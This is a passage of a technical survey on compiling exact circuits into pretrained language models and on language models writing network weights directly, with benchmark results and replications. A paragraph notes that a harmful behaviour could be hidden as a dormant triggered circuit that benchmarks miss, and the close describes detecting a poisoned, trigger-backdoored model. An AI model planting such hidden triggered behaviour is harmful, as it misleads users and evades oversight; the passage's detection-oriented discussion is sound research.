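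The circuit must also output zero during ordinary text. Sah does this with a flag that is 0 when the circuit is active and 1 when it is inactive. A large negative weight on the flag pushes an inactive neuron's SiLU input to about −307, where the output is too close to zero for a 32-bit number to represent, so the hardware returns exactly zero. When the flag is 0, it adds no rounding error to the calculation.

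### Looking back without position vectors

Rotary encoding rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by angles proportional to the token's position. If a head uses fixed patterns as its query and key, the score depends only on distance. For a token $\delta$ positions away from the one the head should read, it is proportional to

$$S(\delta)=\sum_m w_m\cos(\omega_m\delta)$$

where $\omega_m$ is the rotation speed of pair $m$ and the weights $w_m$ add up to 1. Many pairs in Granite rotate very slowly, so with positive weights even wrong tokens score at least 0.61. Sah makes some weights negative, which lowers the score of every wrong token up to 1,024 positions away to −0.355 or less. Tokens outside the calculation have keys and values of zero, so they score 0. If the wanted token is missing, attention goes to them and the head copies nothing, much as the start marker works in the hand-built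 induction head. The head also copies the source token's reference value, because that token has its own $\lambda$. With only positive weights, Granite's accuracy was 15.0%.

In Qwen, 24 of the 32 layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a fixed-size memory instead of attending to earlier tokens. They also take direct input from the three previous tokens. Sah makes the new parts of 12 of these layers clear their memory at every step and uses them only to shift values by one to three positions, or up to nine when chained. Google's Gemma 4 E4B poses a different problem, because its top 18 layers reuse keys and values from lower layers. A logic circuit was always right in the lower layers but only 47.9% of the time when it used those top layers.

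### No free registers

Both language models have 2,560 stream coordinates. Sah adds 1,140 new ones to Granite and 2,555 to Qwen, because the pretrained stream varies in every direction. Clearing any $K$ directions loses, on average, a squared length of at least

$$\sigma_{d-K+1}+\dots+\sigma_d>0$$

where $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_d$ are the variances along the stream's principal directions.

The inequality is consistent with a loss too small to matter. In experiments, though, clearing low-variance directions in Granite to make room for the circuit raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 14.3 to 1,743. The circuit still got 97.5% of bare arithmetic problems right, so the damage was to the language model. Clearing 48 directions, less than 2% of the width, disturbed Granite's next-token predictions 43 to 69 times as much as adding all 1,140 coordinates.

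New coordinates affect the old ones through normalisation. The new coordinates are nearly zero in ordinary text, so they lower the mean square, and RMSNorm makes the language features 20% too large in Granite and 41% too large in Qwen. Sah corrects this by multiplying the features' normalisation weights by $\sqrt{d/(d+K)}$. Without the correction, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, fell from 76.7% to 57.5% in Granite and from 92.7% to 38.5% in Qwen.

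A trained model therefore has no free registers like those in a hand-built one, where a coordinate holds nothing until a component writes to it. If features are in superposition, even a low-variance direction may carry a little of many features, which could explain the damage. But Sah chose directions for their low variance rather than their low effect on the output, and did not retrain the model. Better-chosen directions or some retraining might reduce the damage.

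### Six-digit arithmetic

Sah tested both models on 1,200 additions, subtractions and multiplications of positive and negative whole numbers with up to six digits. In multiplications, the two factors had at most seven digits in total.

| | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights added | 1.33 million (0.036%) | 2.39 million (0.057%) |
| Original model, correct answers | 15.7% | 47.3% |
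| Circuit's own digits correct | 99.2% | 100% |
| Correct answers with the circuit | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Five language benchmarks, before and after | 56.5%, 56.9% | 66.1%, 66.4% |

Some answers are wrong even though the circuit's digits are right, because the language model resumes generating text after the circuit's last digit and sometimes writes another digit. For 10 + −8, Qwen's circuit wrote 2 and the language model then wrote a 0, making the answer 20.

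For comparison, Sah fine-tuned both models on 12,800 arithmetic examples with LoRA, which trains small extra matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The fine-tuned models got 42.2% and 61.7% right, but this is a weak baseline because training lasted only 400 steps. Sah lists 73.7% for the original Qwen in the same comparison (on different problems from those in the table), so fine-tuning apparently made Qwen worse.

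The models' benchmark scores hardly changed, but some of the text they generated did. Only 40 of Granite's 80 continuations and 62 of Qwen's 80 matched the original model's for all 48 tokens. The circuit never switched on in 10,400 prompts outside its range, including ones with decimals, dates and computer code.

Someone could hide a harmful behaviour in the same way, and ordinary benchmarks wouldn't reveal it because the circuit does nothing until its trigger appears. Sah recommends inspecting the weights for unexpected matrix sizes and for blocks of coordinates that don't interact with the rest.

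The circuit's output also has to be in the format the language model normally uses. Granite usually writes up to three digits as one token, but an early version of the circuit wrote each digit as its own token. Accuracy on 60 school maths problems then fell from 68.3% to 36.7%, although the circuit had calculated correctly in 18 of the 19 newly failed problems. For example, Granite treated "6" followed by "4" as 6.4. The original Granite made similar mistakes when Sah gave it numbers split this way. Writing digits in the usual groups raised accuracy to 70.0%.

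### Carries in 16 bits

Both models normally run in bfloat16, which can represent only multiples of ½ between 64 and 128. To multiply, Granite's circuit adds products of digits column by column and compares sums of up to 81 with thresholds such as 39.5. An error of ½ can therefore cause a wrong carry, which happened in about 1% of Granite's products. For −348 × 29, Granite wrote −9,082 instead of −10,092.

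Sah proves that the error stays below 0.15 with 32-bit numbers, and the products that had failed came out right. In bfloat16, the proof covers only sums up to 28. The circuit can run in 32 bits while the rest of the model uses 16 or even 4. Qwen's circuit had no wrong carries in bfloat16, because Qwen reads numbers one digit at a time and the circuit stores each digit as bits. A separate circuit for six-digit division approximates the reciprocal with a curve. It was right in all 10,000 tests with 32-bit numbers but only 56.1% of the time in bfloat16.

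### Training a model to follow a program

Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, made room in the existing stream by training. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large, an older language model, to follow three compiled Tracr programs, one program per copy of the model. A learned linear map translates GPT-2's stream into the Tracr network's coordinates, and the loss has three parts:

$$L=L_{\text{answers}}+L_{\text{program}}+L_{\text{text}}$$

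The first part of the loss penalises wrong answers, the second penalises differences in direction between the translated stream and the compiled one at each layer, and the third penalises changes to GPT-2's predictions on web text. During training, everything outside the translated directions was also swapped with another example's values, so that the model couldn't rely on information stored there.

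The trained models were 99.9% accurate at checking brackets, 99.2% at counting x's and 95.0% at addition. Ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better on all three tasks. In the bracket model, which Vergara-Browne and Soto examined most closely, the map makes the program's variables readable at every token. Adding noise along the map's directions hurt performance more than adding it in random directions, so the model uses them.

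The models were less convincing on unfamiliar inputs:

| Test | Can the program do it? | Tracr-Injection | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, last one missing | yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets, up to three times as long | no | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets, a new kind | no | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Addition, carries through every digit | yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Counting, only x's | yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
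| Counting, other letters replaced | yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |

GPT-2 did well on all the bracket tests and badly on the others. These results don't match where the programs succeed and fail, so GPT-2 isn't reliably following them, although it has learned to represent their variables.

### Processors and a second language model

Agrawal (2026), in *Qwenputer*, put a whole 32-bit processor into Qwen 3.5 4B and used Gated DeltaNet layers as its memory. Such a layer stores a matrix $M$ and updates it with a key $k$ and a value $v$:

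$$M\leftarrow gM+\beta\,k\,(v-gM^\top k)^\top$$

If $k$ is one-hot and $g=\beta=1$, this update adds the new value minus the old one to a single row, which then holds exactly $v$. The looped computer of Giannou and colleagues overwrites values in the same way, but here the operation is already part of the pretrained model's architecture.

The processor occupies 11 compiled layers placed before Qwen's own layers. It passes the official tests for its instruction set and runs C programs, according to OpenNET's *Qwenputer* (2026), a Russian news report. Qwen requests a calculation as if calling an external tool, and the compiled layers write the reply. Agrawal stresses that this needs no external tool, but a separate program must still load the processor's software and hide its working tokens from Qwen, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwenputer* (2026), a Korean summary. On sets of 40 arithmetic questions,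 Qwen with the processor scored 97.5 to 100%, about the same as Qwen with an ordinary Python tool (95 to 100%).

A later version, QwenPU, can run a tiny language model with 260,000 parameters as a program, using about 25,000 tokens for each character of a story. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, got this down to one token by compiling a story generator directly into the added layers of Qwen 3.5 0.8B. They first trained the generator under constraints that the compiler could reproduce exactly. Its hidden neurons output only 0 or 1, and its weights are small whole numbers. Two ReLU units can then test whether a sum reaches a threshold, as in Loom's subtraction. Because bfloat16 represents every whole number exactly only up to 256, they limited the range of each sum to 511. This keeps the values on at least one side of the threshold within 256, and the compiler can use either side.

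Eight lookup tables in the DeltaNet memory record which character last followed a given context, similar to what an induction head looks up. A flag mutes Qwen's own layers while the generator is running. In tests of 300 characters, the output exactly matched that of the separate integer version. Of 16 ordinary Qwen continuations, 15 stayed the same.

The speed came with drawbacks. The generator predicts text less well than the model in QwenPU (1.145 bits per character, compared with 0.894, where lower is better), and the characters in its stories become inconsistent within a few sentences. The compiled part adds 40 layers before Qwen's 24 and widens the stream from 1,024 to 5,632 coordinates, so a model with 0.8 billion parameters becomes an 18.1 GB file. Chawla and Dhiman acknowledge that a separate small model could run on the same machine and might need fewer resources, but they didn't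 test this.

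## What happens when a language model writes the weights?

Compilers such as Tracr apply translation rules that people worked out in advance. A language model can instead read a description of a task and choose the weights itself, as an agent did for Ganesan's five-parameter adder. Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT named this practice in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, published on 2 November 2026. They reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read a small network's weights and tell what the network does, repair a faulty network and write a working one from scratch, all without gradient descent.

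The post describes eight experiments, which gave Astra very different tools. The table takes its list of tools from Honnibal's *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (2026) and its results from Maier's *Weight-Space Programming* (2026).

| Task | Weights | Could Astra run code? | Could it run the network? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | no | no | 4 of 4 right |
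| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | no | no | 3 of 3 right |
| Name a small language model's language and find its copying heads | 7.2 million | yes | no | all right |
| Repair a controller for a stuck car | 172,000 | no | no, but it saw one recorded failure | success rate from 0 to 100% |
| Write networks for three arcade games | 20,000 | no | no | beat the best trained network in one game |
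| Write a network for 9×9 Go | 1.5 million | yes | up to 50 times | won 81–84% of games against small trained networks |
| Find the flattering model in a pair | 270 million | yes | no; later it saw attention patterns | 0 of 4, then 3 of 3 |
| Make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths | 800 million | yes | up to 50 times | from 7.9 to 48.1% |

Honnibal objects that the post's summary first describes what Astra can do "just by looking at the raw weights" and then discusses Qwen as if the method were the same. Astra read raw numbers without tools in only three experiments, on networks with at most 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, it used Python to analyse the weights.

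### Reading the first layer

The game-playing networks take a 10-by-10 grid as input, with separate channels labelled "agent", "moving objects" and so on, so each first-layer weight belongs to a known square and type of object. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of Python to measure the size of each input's outgoing weights and plot them as a heatmap. For Breakout, the agent channel stands out along the bottom row, where the paddle moves. Inputs that are never active during training get no gradient and keep their small initial weights, so the heatmap roughly shows where each object appeared.

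Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated several of the experiments in three days (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Astra named the right game in all 12 attempts, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. They also trained networks on three games of their own. In one, a version of Whac-A-Mole, the agent hits a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found all nine holes and named the game, but thought the agent collected moles by stepping on them. An earlier network had used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six. Astra was clearly reading the weights, but it learned more from them about where things were than about what the agent did.

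Smaller models can do some of this too. Willison (2026) reported success with an open model in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*. When Goworek and colleagues tested the same model, it gave the right game in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 for shuffled weights.

The experiment on small language models is better evidence that Astra can find mechanisms. Astra multiplied weight matrices to look for copying heads, and in all three models it identified exactly the heads that measurements had found. The method came from Elhage and colleagues' 2021 framework, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. Maier points out that using a published human technique fits poorly with the post's suggestion that Astra's abilities may exceed what we would expect from people.

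### Breakout with 815 weights

Astra wrote each of its arcade-game networks in a single reply, without tools. For comparison, Takehi and colleagues trained networks of the same design for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Astra's network scored 517 points at Breakout, against 25 for the trained one, but scored slightly lower at Asterix (53 to 55) and clearly lower at Seaquest (53 to 89). The Breakout baseline was probably weak, because Goworek and colleagues cite a well-tuned PPO network that scored about 679, although the scores may not be directly comparable.

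The networks from their own three runs with Astra scored 514, 550 and 307 at Breakout. To test whether Astra was reproducing a network from its training data, they also asked it for networks that play mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout. These averaged 515 points on both versions, while a network written for the standard game scored almost nothing on either.

Of the 20,486 weights in the original Breakout network, only 815 are nonzero, and only six of the 32 first-layer neurons do anything. Two track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. No neuron takes input from the bricks. The weights into the second layer are as large as 1,000, so its neurons are always fully on or fully off, much like flags.

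Goworek and colleagues gave two agents the network's weights and the rules of the game. The agents could analyse the weights but not run the network. Each agent translated the network into a Python program within about six minutes. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

Maier notes that the MIT post omits an obvious comparison with the same strategy written as ordinary code. Goworek and colleagues made that comparison, and every model's programs scored higher than its networks. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but its networks scored only about 31. Two months later, Astra's networks scored half to two thirds as high as its programs. Older models could already devise a good strategy, so the newer models mainly improved at translating one into weights.

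### Stopping a model from looping

Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, often gets stuck repeating the same few lines. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, 93% of its answers reached the length limit. Astra found a way to reduce this looping. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs Astra's steps from the logs that Takehi and colleagues released.

Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with one productive piece of reasoning and one looping version of it. It ran the model on all eight and compared the average residual-stream vectors. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the direction $u$ in which the stream moves when the model loops. Astra then changed the output vectors $w_j$ of some MLP neurons to

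$$w_j-\alpha\,(u^\top w_j)\,u$$

With $\alpha=1$, a neuron no longer pushes the stream along $u$. Astra settled on $\alpha=6$, which makes the neuron push five times as hard in the opposite direction. It edited 64 neurons in each of two layers. Each neuron has one weight for each of the 1,024 stream coordinates it writes to, so the edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

| | Before | After |
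|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, correct | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the length limit | 93% | 33% |

The edit removed an obstacle but added no mathematical ability. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, accuracy rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at most. Maier adds that Astra had only one attempt at each budget. With 25 runs of the model instead of 50, accuracy on MATH-500 reached only 14.1%, so repeating the experiment might give quite different results.

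Goedecke argues that a competent human researcher would have done the same thing, since comparing two sets of texts to find a direction is a standard technique. Barry shows that much of the work didn't need a language model. Astra spent about eight of its ten hours choosing which neurons to edit and how strongly. Barry turned that choice into a linear program, which looks for the smallest edit that pushes looping tokens away from $u$ and barely affects productive ones. A solver needed only a couple of runs of about a minute each. In Barry's tests, this edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's, and changed an eighth as many weights. When Barry used a simple repetition detector to find the direction, with no help from Astra, the edit still scored 47.8%.

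### Thirteen algorithms and four language tasks

The MIT post included networks for only a few tasks, and its game networks weren't transformers. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had Claude agents write transformers for 17 tasks. Each agent started with a file that defined a three-layer transformer with 64 stream coordinates and an empty function for setting the weights. The agent could change the architecture, but could not train the network, fit weights to data or compute answers outside the network. After each attempt, it saw the network's accuracy on 200 examples and revised its code, for 30 to 50 rounds. Another agent then checked the networks for broken rules, and Mehta and colleagues excluded the few that failed.

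Thirteen tasks, such as sorting, multiplication and converting dates to a standard format, had a known algorithm. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each one twice, and all 26 networks got all 2,000 new examples right. The networks usually reached 99% accuracy within the first tenth of the rounds, and Opus spent the rest making them smaller. Its smallest perfect networks had a median of 166 parameters. Networks written by the weaker models Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 were also about 100% accurate on these tasks, but their medians were 41,600 and 100,000 parameters.

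The network for the greatest common divisor uses a version of Euclid's algorithm. Any number that divides both $A$ and $B$ also divides their difference, so the network can replace the pair with $(|A-B|,\ \min(A,B))$ without changing the answer. Starting from 48 and 18, it gets

$$(48,18)\to(30,18)\to(12,18)\to(6,12)\to(6,6)\to(0,6)\to(6,0)$$

and further steps leave the pair (6, 0) unchanged. Three ReLU neurons are enough for one step, because

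$$|A-B|=\mathrm{ReLU}(A-B)+\mathrm{ReLU}(B-A),\qquad \min(A,B)=\mathrm{ReLU}(A)-\mathrm{ReLU}(A-B)$$

The agent repeated a block of three ReLU neurons 1,000 times. That is just enough for 999 and 1, the slowest pair of numbers up to 999.

The other four tasks involved ordinary language, and no exact algorithm exists for them. The agent's networks did much better than always giving the most common answer on three of them: classifying questions, judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They did worse than that baseline at recognising paraphrases. The best sentiment network has a neuron for each of 1,515 hand-written word patterns. An attention layer detects earlier negating words and reverses any positive evidence that follows them, and the last layer adds up the evidence.

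To test whether people could understand these networks, Mehta and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to describe each task's best network in at most 200 words. A fresh session then rebuilt the network from only the description and the task. They did this twice per task. Every rebuilt algorithmic network was 100% accurate, and the language networks lost 1.4 percentage points on average.

The perfect scores are weak evidence by themselves, because Opus could solve all 13 algorithmic tasks without a description. On those tasks, the rebuilt networks had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals on average, while control networks built without a description had 2,043 times as many. On the language tasks, the rebuilt networks' answers had a correlation of 0.74 with the originals', compared with 0.51 for the control. The descriptions therefore convey much of the design. However, the same model wrote,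 described and rebuilt the networks, so a person might need a description longer than 200 words.

Mehta and colleagues also had agents write features for predicting brain activity. The accuracy of one model, which predicted how the brain responds to stories, suddenly jumped. Because the features were readable, the cause was easy to trace. The new features encoded how far into the story each word came, which let the model predict a drift at the start and end of each scan that had nothing to do with language.

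### Programs in the form of a network

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) used 20 unpublished games because strong language models may have seen solutions to familiar tasks such as Breakout or sorting. Nine language models read each game's source code, but not its test levels, and then had to produce a network that could play those levels.

| What the four strongest models wrote, with feedback | Test levels solved |
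|---|---|
| Weights for a fixed network with 57,289 parameters | 33–56% |
| A network of their own design | 68–90% |
| An ordinary Python program | 97–100% |

In the networks these models designed themselves, 93% of the parameters are exactly zero, and 90% of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two. The networks compute logical operations much as hand-built ones do, with AND as a product and NOT as $1-\min(\mathrm{ReLU}(x),1)$. Lehmann also examined 21 of Mehta and colleagues' language networks and found that 99% of the parameters are zero and 95% of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two. Lehmann's study encouraged this style by forbidding the models to fit or search for weights.

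One possible advantage of writing a network instead of a program is that training could improve it further. Lehmann tried this with PPO on the fixed networks, and the first update removed most of their success:

| Change to the written weights | Test levels solved |
|---|---|
| none | 51% |
| random noise, a ten-millionth of the typical weight | 31% |
| random noise, a ten-thousandth of the typical weight | 5% |
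| PPO's first update | 4% |
| random change of the same size as that update | 6% |

A random change to the weights did about as much damage as PPO's update, so the problem was the networks' sensitivity to change rather than the direction of the update. At the lowest noise level, most of the damage came from weights that should have been exactly zero. When Lehmann added no noise to those weights, the networks still solved 45% of levels. The fixed network also repeats one block 128 times per move, which may let small errors grow, as they would in Loom without its rounding layer.

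Lehmann then asked for weights that tolerate noise. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote networks that withstood about 10,000 times as much noise as the earlier ones, but PPO's first update was also 10 to 100 times larger, and the networks again lost most of their success. The result comes mainly from three or four of the games, and the networks got a reward only for completing a level, which makes reinforcement learning difficult. It doesn't show that every written network would break under every kind of training.

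### Tasks without a short program

Recognising handwritten digits is hard to reduce to a few rules. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a digit classifier in one reply, without seeing any images. Its networks averaged 50% accuracy, while a network of the same design reached 97% after training. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit was 82% accurate.

Feedback helps a lot. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, had Claude Fable 5.2 write the weights of a different network over 50 rounds. After each round, Claude saw the network's accuracy and typical mistakes on 10,000 training images. Three runs reached 88 to 91% accuracy on new images. Claude began with hand-drawn templates and line detectors, as researchers did before networks learned their own features. Later it used some rounds to measure the training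 images and rebuilt the classifier from the results. The data therefore influenced the weights, even though the rules forbade fitting.

Factual knowledge is a different problem, because someone has to write down each fact. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (Ok and Lee, 2026) used four-option science questions to test networks written by language models. When free to choose the structure, three language models all built a sparse table with one fact per row. The best table, written by Claude Opus 5.5, answered 54.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 36.1% for a two-layer transformer written by the same model. Qwen3.5-0.8B, after ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning, got 82.1%.

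In the table, a reader can trace an answer to a sentence. For "Which adaptation helps a bird fly?", the strongest match is the row "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly". Deleting one written fact changes only about one answer out of 3,530. When Claude wrote the same facts into a transformer, the transformer did worse than a keyword search through the sentences. Ok and Lee attribute this to interference between overlapping keys, the same kind of cross-talk that limits hand-built fact-storing MLPs.

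### Proving that written weights are right

Simple weights also make a network easier to verify. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) examined 15 small networks that a language model had written from plain-language specifications. They proved 12 of them correct for every input in a stated range, although one first needed a correction. That network works out the day of the week, and the language model had set one constant to 4 instead of 5, so every answer was a day off.

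The proofs cover the rounded arithmetic that real hardware uses. If a neuron's inputs $x_j$, weights $w_j$ and constant $b$ are whole numbers, its sum is exact in 32-bit arithmetic whenever

$$\sum_j |w_jx_j|+|b|\le 2^{24}$$

because no partial sum can exceed the range in which 32-bit numbers represent every whole number. The order of addition then doesn't matter, and running the network on every possible input amounts to a proof.

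Some networks have too many possible inputs to test every one. One network checks 16-digit card numbers with the Luhn checksum, which doubles every second digit and tests whether all the resulting digits add up to a multiple of ten. There are $10^{16}$ possible numbers, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that only 145 internal states can occur as the network builds up its sums digit by digit, and checking those states took a tenth of a second.

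A proof can also show where a network fails. The shortest-path network passed every test on graphs with up to 200 nodes, but it is correct only for distances up to 4,096. Bhattacharjee and colleagues correctly predicted that, on a path with steps of length 5, it would first fail at step 820.

They then gave 30 new specifications to fresh sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 and proved 25 of the first attempts exact. The other five computed taxes to within 11 cents. None of the certified networks is a transformer. Softmax would complicate the proofs because its exponentials are generally not whole numbers or short binary fractions.

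### Test cases for interpretability

The 30 sessions used about 1.4 million tokens, so making networks with a documented design now takes little compute. Language models can write weights without RASP, in which GPT-4-turbo often made mistakes in 2024. They can also cover tasks that don't suit RASP, such as playing games. These networks could make benchmarks with known circuits much more varied.

A language model's explanation of the weights it wrote can still be wrong, so it needs checking. For five such networks, Lehmann used the explanations to predict what switching off certain components would do, then switched them off. Fourteen of the 17 predictions held and three failed. In one that held, switching off channels that spread information across the grid reduced success from 97% to zero.

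Networks written by a language model look very different from trained ones, as Tracr's do. Astra's network for Breakout uses 4% of its weights, with a median size of 10, while a network trained with PPO uses nearly all of its weights, with a median size of 0.08. Goworek and colleagues suggest that written networks would be more useful as test cases if language models learned to write weights that look more like trained ones.

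Some written networks also use solutions that training doesn't find. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a network of the same design on more than 10 million card numbers, but it did no better than chance on the Luhn check. When the digits are random, any 15 of the 16 reveal nothing about whether the number is valid, so a network can't improve by learning part of the rule first.

Reading trained language models remains much harder for Astra than reading its own Breakout network. Goworek and colleagues trained two models with 190 million parameters, one of them on poisoned data that taught it to produce gibberish after a trigger word. Astra could read the weights as text but couldn't run any code. It picked out the poisoned model in all 10 attempts, because a few rare tokens had unusual embeddings, but it mistook those tokens for the trigger. When the poisoning came only at the end of training,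 it chose correctly in 7 of 10 attempts, which could easily be luck. It never found the trigger word.
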